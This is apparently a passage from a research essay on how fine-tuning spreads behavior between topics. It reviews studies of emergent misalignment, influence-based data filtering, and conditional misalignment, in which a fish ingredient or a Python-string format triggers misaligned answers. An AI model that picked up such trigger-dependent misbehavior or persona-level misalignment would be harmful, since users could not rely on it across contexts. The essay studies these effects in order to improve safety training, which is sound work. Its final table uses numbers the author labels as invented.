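Overconfidence is harder to classify. It could be a moral matter, since an adviser who hides uncertainty takes a risk with someone else's career, but it is also a matter of tone. The words "only", "solely" or "exclusively" occur in six of the ten most influential replies and in none of the ten least influential. Yet the advice itself is sometimes similar, and replies in both groups tell people not to bother with formal training. Retraining on the same bad advice with the absolute wording softened would show how much of the influence comes from that wording.

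Harm potential is the rubric's nearest equivalent to stakes. User vulnerability is a partial proxy for power, because someone who is desperate or ill-informed depends more on the adviser. Neither correlated notably with influence. The most obviously vulnerable user in the 20 published examples is an engineer whose mental health is suffering. The reply claims that no suitable well-being programs exist and suggests more technical courses. That example is among the least influential.

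This null result is only weak evidence that stakes and power don't affect influence, because the data give them little chance to matter.

Career advice seldom puts anyone in danger, so the stakes vary little between examples. If stakes had a correlation of 0.4 with influence across all kinds of requests, but only half the usual spread within career advice, the correlation there would be 0.21. It would shrink to about 0.13 if noise made up half the variation in the judge's ratings and a fifth of the variation in the influence scores. With almost 6,000 examples, this correlation would be statistically clear but easy to dismiss as unimportant.

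Every example is also harmful, so the data contain no cases in which the right response depends on the stakes. The rubric tests whether serious harm makes a bad example more potent, whereas a safe assistant needs to act differently when the stakes differ. Consent is missing altogether. The advice mainly affects the person who asked for it, so no example resembles a daughter moving her father's savings.

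In a separate check, Paulo and colleagues divided the test questions into three groups, including one about emergencies and other dangers, such as burning oil or a child who may have swallowed a battery, and one asking for the model's opinions and wishes. Scores calculated from one group predicted misalignment on the other groups nearly as well as those groups' own scores did. This suggests that the advice acts mostly through something general, as the persona explanation of emergent misalignment would predict, and that the stakes of the test question make little difference to which training examples matter. But the check did not compare high-stakes with low-stakes training examples, so it can't show whether high-stakes advice has a special effect on high-stakes questions.

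### Different models, different rankings

Paulo and colleagues repeated the ranking with ten other models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left it better aligned than removing the least influential fifth. But the rankings differed between models. The rank correlation on car advice was between 0.3 and 0.6 for most pairs of models, and on career and educational advice it was negative for some pairs. Different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise alone can't explain the differences between models. If every model's scores are about that reliable, correcting for noise raises the range for car advice only to roughly 0.4 to 0.75.

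Retraining confirmed that the differences matter. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually produced a smaller gap between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not consistently agree better than models from different families, and scores could transfer better in one direction than the other. Scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model produced only about half the gap in the 7-billion-parameter model that the smaller model's own scores did.

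Any claim that the kernel groups situations by consent or stakes must therefore specify a model. If learning from human text made moral features dominate gradient similarity, models trained on broadly similar text should rank harmful examples in broadly similar ways, and negative correlations between their rankings would be surprising. However, these examples vary little in moral features, so models could give those features the same weight and still rank the examples differently because of other features. The scores also depend on each model's misaligned answers and its adapter, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in the target rather than in the similarity between inputs.

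### Replacing example answers with a direction

An influence score based on example answers can pick up whatever else those answers contain. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answers with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". If $a(x')$ is the vector of activations at one layer for a test text $x'$, the new target is $f_v(x')=\langle v,a(x')\rangle$. One small training step on example $z$ changes it by

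$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta f_v(x'),\nabla_\theta\ell(z)\rangle=-\eta\;v^{\top}J(x')\,J(z)^{\top}\,\delta(z),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and $\delta(z)$ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the activations. The product $J(x')J(z)^{\top}$ is a kernel for the hidden layer. Concept Influence adds an inverse Hessian to this formula. The test text still enters through $J(x')$, so its topic and wording can affect the score, but the target is no longer the probability of particular words.

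Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty school mathematics. Half of each data set was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the mixtures, scored the examples, and retrained after filtering. A judge rated the models for evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the data sets and both traits. For evil in Qwen, it was the best of four methods on every data set. Training on all the insecure code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, but training on a subset chosen by influence gave scores about ten times as high.

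The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The ordinary influence functions used only the answers that most strongly showed the trait, while a trait direction usually comes from contrasting responses with and without the trait. Some of the new method's advantage may come from that contrast. The centered score that Paulo and colleagues used would be a fairer baseline.

There is some evidence that using the direction helps influence scores reflect meaning. One test answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder to see which themes had influenced this answer. Ordinary influence functions ranked themes such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants highest, while Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest. This is one hand-picked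 answer, but filtering by theme also changed the evil score more when Concept Influence chose the themes.

"Evil" is still a broad trait of a speaker. A miscalculated sum harms nobody, so when training on mathematical mistakes makes a model more evil, the score presumably tracks their effect on the persona. That effect is more general than topic and less specific than consent. The method could in principle use a direction for missing consent, but a researcher would first have to show that the direction represents consent rather than something like secretive wording.

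Two faster approximations show what the gradients contribute. Both skip the Hessian and replace $J(x')J(z)^{\top}$ with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the hidden-layer kernel is the same for every pair of texts. The first, projection difference, measures how much further the training answer lies along $v$ than the model's own answer to the same request. The second, the vector filter, uses only the training answer and ran 20 times as fast as Concept Influence. These approximations often did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on both of those subjects. On faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. Gradients seem most useful when behavior spreads between distant subjects, which is also where good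 predictions matter most for safety training.

### Activations compared with gradients

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested a score computed only from activations on a fault that developers had not planted. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant refuses certain harmful requests before its preference training (DPO). Afterwards, it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. For 150 prompts that trigger this, Xiao and Aranguri ran the harmful and the harmless response through the pre-DPO model and averaged the differences in activations into a single vector. For each of the 378,341 training pairs, they likewise subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's, then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that vector.

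The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining without the top-ranked pairs. The rate was 7.6% with all the data. The gradient method adapts LESS to also contrast harmful with harmless answers.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

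Gradients worked better than activations for the smallest removal and much worse for the largest. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples unlike the target. The largest gradient-based removal may also have included protective pairs, as seems to have happened with heavy filtering of Tulu 3. The reported uncertainty covers the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. Results for the random removals alone vary by 1.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

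Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate further, to 1.7% with activations and 2.5% with gradients. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so part of the drop may come from weakening the preference training in general.

The activation ranking sorts response pairs by compliance and refusal, much like the two-sided gradient score on ordinary instructions. According to Goodfire's companion article, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses in all five of the top pairs, and the reverse is true of the bottom five. A request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks is near the top, and a request for an elaborate insult for an annoying person is at the very bottom. These requests are similar in topic and moral seriousness, and differ mainly in which response is marked as accepted in the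 training data. In another of the bottom five, the accepted response refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show, which hardly anyone would call harmful.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report a less favorable result for gradients. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, before its instruction training, on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless chats, and then tested different ways of removing half the data. The misalignment rate was 18.7% with all the data, 13.9% after random removal, 12.2% after removal by EK-FAC, 2.7% after removal by a classifier trained on activations, and zero after removal by a language model judge. Topic may have helped the classifier and the judge, since all the harmful examples were about finance and the harmless ones were general chats. In the mixture that Paulo and colleagues used,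 good and bad advice covered the same field, and EK-FAC performed comparably to the other methods.

EK-FAC removed 71% of the financial advice in that test. Another activation method removed slightly less, 68%, but still cut misalignment to 6.1%. So EK-FAC had trouble recognizing the bad data and also missed the examples that most affected misalignment. It did well at finding the most influential examples in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in starting model, data and target, and no retraining run has yet separated the effects of these differences.

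Rosser and Lee also tried to remove broad habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, by filtering a small general training set. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained such phrases, but removing the 10% that any method ranked highest reduced the habit no more than removing documents at random. Refusal was the only habit that filtering reliably reduced. Most of the others also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as parts of an assistant persona, which almost any assistant data can bring out.

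## Transfer of trained values and styles across topics

A transfer experiment trains a model to respond a certain way on one topic and measures how its responses change on others. If fine-tuning follows the kernel account, training on one topic can change answers on another only if their gradients overlap, so researchers can learn something about the kernel without calculating it. But they can't tell from the result what the overlap consists of. Suppose a developer trains the father's assistant to hold off on medical changes he hasn't agreed to, and it also becomes more careful with his savings. The assistant may have generalized the lesson about consent, or it may have become more likely to write "check with him first" in reply to anything.

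### Transfer between kinds of bias

*The Neural Tangent Kernel of Alignment* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes two small transfer experiments inspired by Ren and Sutherland's formula. In the first, a reasoning model wrote pairs of neutral and stereotyped completions in five domains, and a separate model was trained on each domain with DPO to prefer the neutral completions. The table shows how much each model's preference for neutral completions grew in all five domains.

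| Tested on | Trained on gender | Trained on race | Trained on profession | Trained on politics | Trained on religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Profession | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Politics | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Religion | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The preference grew by an average of 1.00 in the trained domain and 0.36 in the others. The average effect of one domain on another was 0.50 among gender, race and profession and 0.44 between politics and religion, but only 0.28 between these two groups.

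The table is roughly what a symmetric kernel would produce if the overall strength of training varied by domain. Training on race moved gender by 0.74, while training on gender moved race by 0.51, but differences in the amount of data or the size of the errors could explain this asymmetry. Suppose training on domain $t$ changes domain $e$ by $s_t\,K(e,t)$, where $K$ is symmetric and $s_t$ is the overall strength of training on $t$. Multiplying the effects around a loop of three domains should then give the same product in either direction. Going from gender to race to profession and back gives 0.51 × 0.53 × 0.44 = 0.119, and the reverse route gives 0.41 × 0.35 × 0.74 = 0.106. In the worst of the ten possible loops, the two products differ by 41%, and adjusting each of the six entries by about 6% would remove that difference. However, a kernel that followed shared vocabulary would also be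 symmetric.

Other researchers have also found transfer between kinds of bias. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B against gender bias reduced its bias on other dimensions. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that small models trained only on gender and race also shifted on nationality, religion and physical appearance.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) uses a test that partly reveals what transfers. A typical question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a good teacher. With no other information, the right answer is "Not answerable". Another version describes the teachers' experience and reviews, and the right answer is one of the two teachers. A model that had only learned to say "Not answerable" would improve on the first version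 and get worse on the second.

After DPO training on gender questions, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all became more accurate on the informative version for every attribute, so they had not just learned to avoid answering. Average gains were larger on the informative version (26.4%, 11.4% and 5.5%) than on the uninformative one (2.8%, 3.7% and 2.9%), and all three models became significantly worse at uninformative questions about physical appearance. The models may have become more willing to name someone, which would explain both results. Mistral also learned to reply with a single letter as instructed, which accounts for some of its improvement. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about fairness from learning the format.

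### Universal rights and cultural context

The second experiment in *The Neural Tangent Kernel of Alignment* used Qwen1.5-1.8B and answers that expressed opposing values. On child marriage, for instance, a universalist answer appeals to every child's rights, while a relativist answer appeals to cultural differences. The margin is the log-probability of the relativist answer minus that of the universalist answer. Training toward universalist answers about rights moved the margin on rights by 3.04 and the margins in three untrained domains by 1.42 to 1.58, all toward universalism. The starting margins were between −35 and −56, so universalist answers were overwhelmingly more likely both before and after training, and shifts of this size may not change anything the model writes.

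The three untrained domains moved almost equally, by about 49% as much as the trained domain. The untrained domains moved about 39% as much when the training was on justice instead, and 36% as much after relativist training on family questions. The additive kernel described earlier, which has one component shared by all the domains and a separate one for each topic, predicts equal shifts.

A fixed kernel fits the results of a later stage of the experiment less well. Universalist training on justice moved the family margin by 0.61 in a fresh model, but by only 0.06 in a model that had just learned relativist answers about the family. If the gradient features had stayed fixed, the earlier training should have made little difference. In all three runs, the domain the model had learned first moved least in the second phase. This suggests that the features changed, but the article reports one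 run for each order and no gradient measurements.

The shared component may be vocabulary rather than a value. Both sample universalist answers in the article describe something as a universal right, and both relativist answers mention culture and context. Training on any one domain could therefore have raised the probability of those words in the others. A fairer test would use universalist answers that avoid the vocabulary of rights, or relativist answers that use it.

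*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to match the distribution of people's answers to surveys. Training on any one topic improved the match on nearly all the others. However, the models gave their survey answers as letters, and their free-form answers did not noticeably change. Transfer across topics but not formats is what one would expect from the gradients that Kim and colleagues measured.

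### Transfer among 49 values

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, and trained separate models on 49 of them, using four starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The values include honest feedback on creative work and respect for a user's risky choices. The tests had a model choose between two actions in situations where two values conflict, and a language model judged which value the chosen action served.

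The transfer score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieves. If training on one value raises the rate at which a model follows another value from 40% to 70% of situations, the score is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. If the rate falls, the score is the decrease divided by the starting rate, with a minus sign.

Similarity between written descriptions of two values hardly predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Liu and colleagues also measured how a model's activations differ between responses that follow a value and responses that oppose it. Similarity between these differences correlated with transfer at 0.45. No symmetric measure could do much better than 0.89, because training on one value sometimes affects a second value more than training on the second affects the first. This limit is high, so transfer between values is mostly symmetric, as a plain kernel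 would require.

Because the judge scored actions, a shared phrase is less likely to explain this transfer than it is to explain the universalism result. Style is harder to rule out because several of the values are about style, such as avoiding padding, excessive caveats and a preachy tone. Two values could affect each other because both favor short, direct replies. Liu and colleagues also tried gradients of the DPO loss, but took them with respect to activations, not parameters. Using these gradients again treats the hidden-layer kernel discussed earlier as the same for every pair of texts, so it doesn't test whether the real kernel predicts transfer.

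The similarities between values were much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. By contrast, the rankings of bad advice by Paulo and colleagues often differed between models. Models may organize broad values in similar ways even if the individual examples that do the most damage differ from model to model. Extra training can still change how a model generalizes. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, intended to teach underlying principles, changed how models responded to later fine-tuning.

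### Good behavior in the wrong context

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of consent in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained models on advice that is right in one context and tested them in a context where the same advice is wrong. For example, advising researchers to keep or share their data is often right, but keeping or sharing data from a mobile app's users may require the users' permission. Each of the three training sets had 1,000 examples, and a language model had checked that the replies were appropriate.

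One training set raised the rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another, which described choosing farm animals by sex, a normal practice in breeding, raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality among people from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Each training set mainly raised misalignment on its matching test. In Llama 3 8B, the animal-breeding data raised the rate to 51.1% on gender equality but only from 2.2% to 7.6% on privacy.

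The test questions were deliberately worded like the training requests, so Bakman and colleagues had a language model rephrase the privacy questions as differently as possible. In another version, the rephrased questions also avoided the 20 words that most strongly triggered the trained behavior. The rates fell in both cases but stayed well above their starting values, so shared words explain only part of the transfer. The rest may come from the kind of decision involved, such as what to do with some data, because the rephrased questions kept their original goals and constraints. That similarity isn't a moral feature, since the trained behavior carried over to similar decisions even though permission mattered in only one of the two contexts.

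This is poor evidence that a model can't learn the distinction, because the training data contained only one side of it, as if an assistant had seen only requests the father agreed to. Adding as few as 50 correct privacy examples to the 1,000 research examples brought misalignment back to its starting level. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, which makes sense if they have little gradient similarity to privacy questions. But Bakman and colleagues tested the models trained with the 50 examples on other privacy questions, so the result doesn't show whether what a model learns about permission would transfer to a new subject.

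They attribute the effect to similar activations. For a single token, a linear layer's loss gradient is the product $\delta h^{\top}$ of an error signal and the input activations, as in SimpleLoRIF, so two such gradients have the inner product

$$\langle \delta h^{\top},\,\delta' h'^{\top}\rangle=(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h').$$

Gradient similarity thus depends on how similar the activations are and how similar the error signals are. Before fine-tuning, activations on test questions were almost as similar to those on training requests as the latter were to one another. When Bakman and colleagues subtracted, during training, the average activation on the test questions, misalignment fell substantially in most settings. Training loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32 with the subtraction and to 0.94 without it, so weaker learning may explain part of the improvement.

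The effect also occurs with ordinary data. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 Dolly examples that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tire. Training on them led to more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

### The form of the training data

The form of harmful training data also affects how much misalignment it produces. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the form of training sets but kept their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into Python functions that encode the same false rules, and insecure code into advice about programming. Training on the code version of a data set produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on the advice version. The test questions were conversational, so the advice version matched them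 better in form.

They then compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different fine-tuned models. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the direction produced by training on bad medical advice had an average cosine of 0.80 with the one produced by training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Its cosine with the direction from the same medical advice written as code was only 0.46. In this comparison, form mattered more than harmful content, since a strange taste in music harms nobody and the medical advice was equally false in both versions.

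Li and colleagues also report that the closer a question's activations are to those of the training data before fine-tuning, the more evil the model's answers are afterwards. The average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, but this figure is less precise than it looks because it comes from groups of up to 20 questions and from the layer that worked best for each model. Adding random tokens to a question sometimes changed the answers a lot, and distance did not reliably predict those changes.

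They take the pattern as evidence against the persona explanation because, on average, it was absent in models that were only instructed to be evil. But one of the four models, OLMo, followed it as closely when instructed to be evil (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The result also doesn't rule out a persona that becomes active mainly on requests resembling the training data.

### What the training data sets apart

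*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to misbehave depending only on the form of a request. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the coding examples, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With 20% insecure code, the same instructions still produced rates of 22.3% and 31.2%.

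In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and a recipe contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish. Misbehavior then depended on the prompt's topic. After training on data in which 20% of the recipes included fish, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer when the user was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

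The earlier contrast-pair calculation can explain both results. When two groups of training examples require different behavior, whatever they have in common largely cancels and the model learns from what distinguishes them. The clearest difference was format in the mixture of code and conversations, and fish in the recipes. The same reasoning suggests that a model could learn to respond to consent if consent were the only consistent difference between its training examples and the starting kernel gave it enough weight.

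An instruction's form can also matter more than its meaning. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model won't learn to produce it unprompted. Dubiński and colleagues found that such models can still misbehave when given an instruction of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) links how strongly an instruction triggers this misbehavior to how similar the model's internal activations are.

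The control for the insecure-code experiment, in which users request insecure code for teaching, has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on the control data was significantly misaligned when test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The earlier conclusion that training on requested flaws does not spread misalignment therefore holds only for questions without such cues.

Commercial models have comparable problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces unintended behavior to accidental links between format and content in training data. One model, for example, rejects true facts when a question presents them in a particular format.

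### Wording in moral data sets

Experiments on explicitly moral text face the same accidental links. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests whether a model's activations distinguish moral reasoning based on rules from reasoning based on consequences. A classifier that used only short word sequences was perfectly accurate on examples like its training data, because the two kinds of argument came from different templates. On a test set with controlled wording, two such classifiers fell to 50% and 44%, where guessing gives 50%, while a classifier trained on activations scored 59%.

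That remainder is small, and it measures what a classifier can read from the activations rather than what fine-tuning would spread. It may also still reflect wording. A hand-written detector that looked for typical framing phrases still worked on the controlled set, so the activations could have encoded the same cues.

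## How to test for stakes, consent and power

None of the gradient experiments described above changed the stakes, consent or balance of power in a scenario while holding its topic and style fixed. Kim and colleagues varied subject and answer format independently, but their questions had no moral content. Giordani compared requests for flawed code that had different purposes, but their wording also differed. With existing methods, a study could vary a moral feature independently of topic and style and measure how much weight each has in the kernel.

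### Writing the scenarios

Each scenario is a request to an assistant, like the daughter's request about her father's savings, and varies in four ways. In the daughter's case, her father has agreed to the change or knows nothing about it, the stakes are low or high, he depends on her or manages his own life, and the request is a terse message or a polite letter. If every combination appears in each of eight topics, such as medicine, savings and housing, there are 128 kinds of scenario. Four wordings of each make 512 texts.

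Testing every combination is the better choice, because computing gradients takes little compute. Researchers could instead test half of the combinations, as *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) does for four two-valued factors in a study of human readers and writers, but they then couldn't distinguish some joint effects. For example, they might be unable to tell whether consent matters more when the stakes are high or power matters more in polite letters.

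The moral features must not have their own vocabulary. The designers of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that GPT-4o's first drafts relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes. One remedy is to rearrange the same words:

- "Dad told me to move his savings. I haven't told the bank yet."
- "The bank told me to move his savings. I haven't told Dad yet."

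A measure of shared words would treat these as identical, although the father has agreed only in the first. Other pairs should mention him in a different order, so that word position doesn't indicate consent. To test stakes, the daughter could move $3,000 out of $3,200 in one version and $320,000 in the other.

A model may also miss such a small change. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people gave an average moral rating of 2.56 to someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves. The rating fell to −0.32 when the person put debts before food for their children. GPT-4o-mini's rating only moved from 3.70 to 3.81. Researchers should therefore check that the model can tell whether the father agreed before they measure gradients. Otherwise, a weak effect of consent might only mean that the model misread the text.

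The test should also control for style. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains instructions for rewriting a dilemma without changing its moral content, for example by adding one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens. The texts should come from several writers, balanced across the combinations of stakes, consent and power, because Ren and Sutherland's fine-tuned models treated all ChatGPT-written responses as similar.

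### Missing consent or any reason to wait

In these scenarios the assistant should hold off whenever consent is missing, so two requests with the same consent status also have the same right answer. A kernel that groups them together might be grouping them by that answer rather than by consent.

Experiments on model internals suggest that this danger is real. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 models with 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differed in a moral standard such as harm or consent, another standard such as prudence or manners, or a plain description. In each model, the researchers found ten attention heads that strongly affected its moral judgments. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on other judgments of conduct. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt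 contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The models could still tell the standards apart, and for 81 to 92% of prompts they named the one that human raters had chosen.

A kernel might likewise group a secret transfer with a transfer to a mistyped account number, because the assistant should not make either one yet. Training on typing errors could then make the assistant more careful about consent, but the similarity would not be specific to consent. Some scenarios should therefore be ones in which the father has agreed but a practical problem makes it right to wait.

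Liga and colleagues also offer a good model for checking the scenarios. The two phrases in each pair had the same number of tokens and differed in only one to three of them. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four chose the intended better phrase and the intended kind of standard. Of 89 pairs written as moral, 80 passed.

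### From gradients to weights

Every scenario has the same two possible replies, one that goes ahead and one that holds off. Both are sentences of equal length that fit every topic. The output is the log-odds of holding off.

Researchers would calculate the kernel for a pretrained model and for its safety-trained version. Liga and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same plain text, which prevents the chat format from causing a difference between them. But the safety-trained model normally works in the chat format, so its kernel should be measured in that format too. A pretrained model may not reliably reply as an assistant, so a second pair of replies could state a judgment in ordinary prose, such as whether the father would object.

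The next step is a regression that explains the kernel entries by what the two scenarios share:

$$K_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_TT_{ij}+\beta_YY_{ij}+\beta_SS_{ij}+\beta_PP_{ij}+\beta_RR_{ij}+c\,C_{ij}+s\,C_{ij}T_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Each variable is 1 if scenarios $i$ and $j$ match on that feature and 0 otherwise. $T$ stands for topic, $Y$ for style, $S$ for stakes, $P$ for the power relation, $R$ for the right reply and $C$ for consent. The coefficient $c$ is the weight of consent across topics, and $s$ is its extra weight within a topic. These two quantities determined transfer in the earlier contrast-pair calculation. Stakes and power also need product terms, which the formula omits for brevity.

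Researchers should fit the regression to both inner products and cosines, because the length of a vector can depend on style. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an example from activations, in which classifiers for moral dilemmas were disrupted by less added noise than classifiers for single moral principles. The difference disappeared after correcting for scale, because the narrative dilemmas produced smaller activations.

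The 512 texts form 130,816 pairs, but each text appears in 511 of them, so ordinary standard errors would be far too small. A fairer test is to swap "consent" and "no consent" throughout a random selection of topics and fit the regression again. If consent has unrelated effects in different topics, the true labels should not tend to give a larger $c$ than the swapped ones. Eight topics allow 128 distinct labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/128. Four topics would allow only eight labellings, too few for a convincing result however many texts each topic contained.

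The computation is modest. Kim and colleagues compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that preserves inner products on average. For a model with 7 billion parameters, measuring all 2,240 examples took about one hour on one graphics processor.

### An invented result

The table uses invented numbers to show what such a study might find. Each number is the average cosine similarity between the gradient features of scenarios that match in style, stakes, power and the practical conditions of the right reply.

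| What the two scenarios share | Pretrained model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and consent status | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Topic only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Consent status only | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Neither kernel's raw similarities group requests by consent. In both models, two medical requests that differ in consent are more alike than a medical and a financial request that both lack consent.

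A classifier could probably predict consent from the gradient features, since sharing a consent status raises the similarity between topics by an average of 0.04 in the pretrained model. The average doesn't show whether this effect is consistent, so the researcher would have to train the classifier on seven topics and test it on the eighth.

Whether consent has enough weight for ordinary fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. In the pretrained model $c$ is 0.04 and $c+s$ is 0.10, so at most 40% of a consent distinction learned on one topic would carry over to another. In the safety-trained model the limit is 60%. A small training set would fall well short of these limits. Two texts that share every listed property have a cosine of only 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for the peculiarities of each text. With $n$ contrast pairs on one topic, and training to convergence in the kernel regime, the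 share that carries over is

$$\frac{c}{c+s+0.40/n}.$$

This rises from 8% with one pair to 33% with twenty for the pretrained model, and from 20% to 55% for the safety-trained model. A developer who tried only one pair could wrongly conclude that the model had no general sensitivity to consent.

### What would support each expectation

If $c$ were clearly positive in several pretrained models, and fine-tuning then extended the distinction to new topics, the results would support Millidge's view that learning from human text already gives moral distinctions a useful role.

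If $c$ were close to zero in pretrained models while consent remained easy to read out, topic would predict what fine-tuning changes better than consent would. That would be evidence against optimism about ordinary safety training, but it would be little evidence about Soares's sharp left turn.

In the invented table, $c$ triples with safety training. Such a result would suggest that much of the sensitivity came from the developer's examples and might be weak in areas they did not cover. The same pattern for stakes or power would need its own explanation, because a model could weigh consent heavily and power hardly at all.

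### Ruling out simpler explanations

Researchers can test whether wording explains $c$ by adding two variables to the regression: the number of words two scenarios share and the similarity of their text embeddings. If $c$ falls to zero when shared words are included, wording is the likely explanation. If it falls to zero only when the embeddings are included, the result is harder to interpret, because embeddings represent meaning and may reflect consent.

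Embeddings could explain most of the variation in gradient similarity that comes from consent, even if they predict gradient similarity poorly overall. *GradientSpace* (2025) found a poor overall match between embedding similarity and the similarity of LoRA gradients across 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2-7B. But consent would account for only a small part of the variation in a kernel like the one in the table, so a low overall correlation would not show how well embeddings explain that part.

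Activations are a more demanding baseline than text, and there is some reason to expect them to depend less on topic. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) grouped models' written solutions to mathematics problems first by their words and then by the activations behind them. One topic made up more than 70% of the problems in 81.8% of the word-based groups, but in only 36.9% of the activation-based groups.

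Raw activation similarity can also hide a moral difference. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared average activations for virtues and the corresponding vices in 23 models. Only gpt-oss-120b and a variant of it placed the two in opposing directions for all five kinds of moral concern. Kindness and cruelty share much of their subject matter, so subtracting the activations for one member of each contrast pair from those for the other should help. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calculates such differences between a scenario and the same scenario with a changed context, then compares them across scenarios. If activation differences predict the results of fine-tuning as well as gradient differences do, the gradient kernel adds little for this purpose.

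Researchers should also repeat the analysis using only the log-probability of the reply that holds off, and compare the two results. If consent appears only in this one-sided kernel, it may affect how natural a sentence sounds in context but not the choice between the replies.

The tests should cover several model families, because Paulo and colleagues found that the most and least influential examples of bad advice differ between models. A researcher who searches for the layer or checkpoint with the strongest consent effect should then test it on topics left out of the search. Liga and colleagues found that using the same pairs to select and test components made the components look more specific to morality than they were.

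### Training on some scenarios and testing the rest

The kernel can pass all these checks and still fail to predict the effects of training. To test its predictions, researchers would fine-tune the model on contrast pairs from two or three topics and measure how the log-odds of holding off change in all the others. They would then compare the predicted and actual changes for each held-out scenario. The prediction should use the kernel that matches the optimizer, which is the sign-based version for the early steps of Adam.

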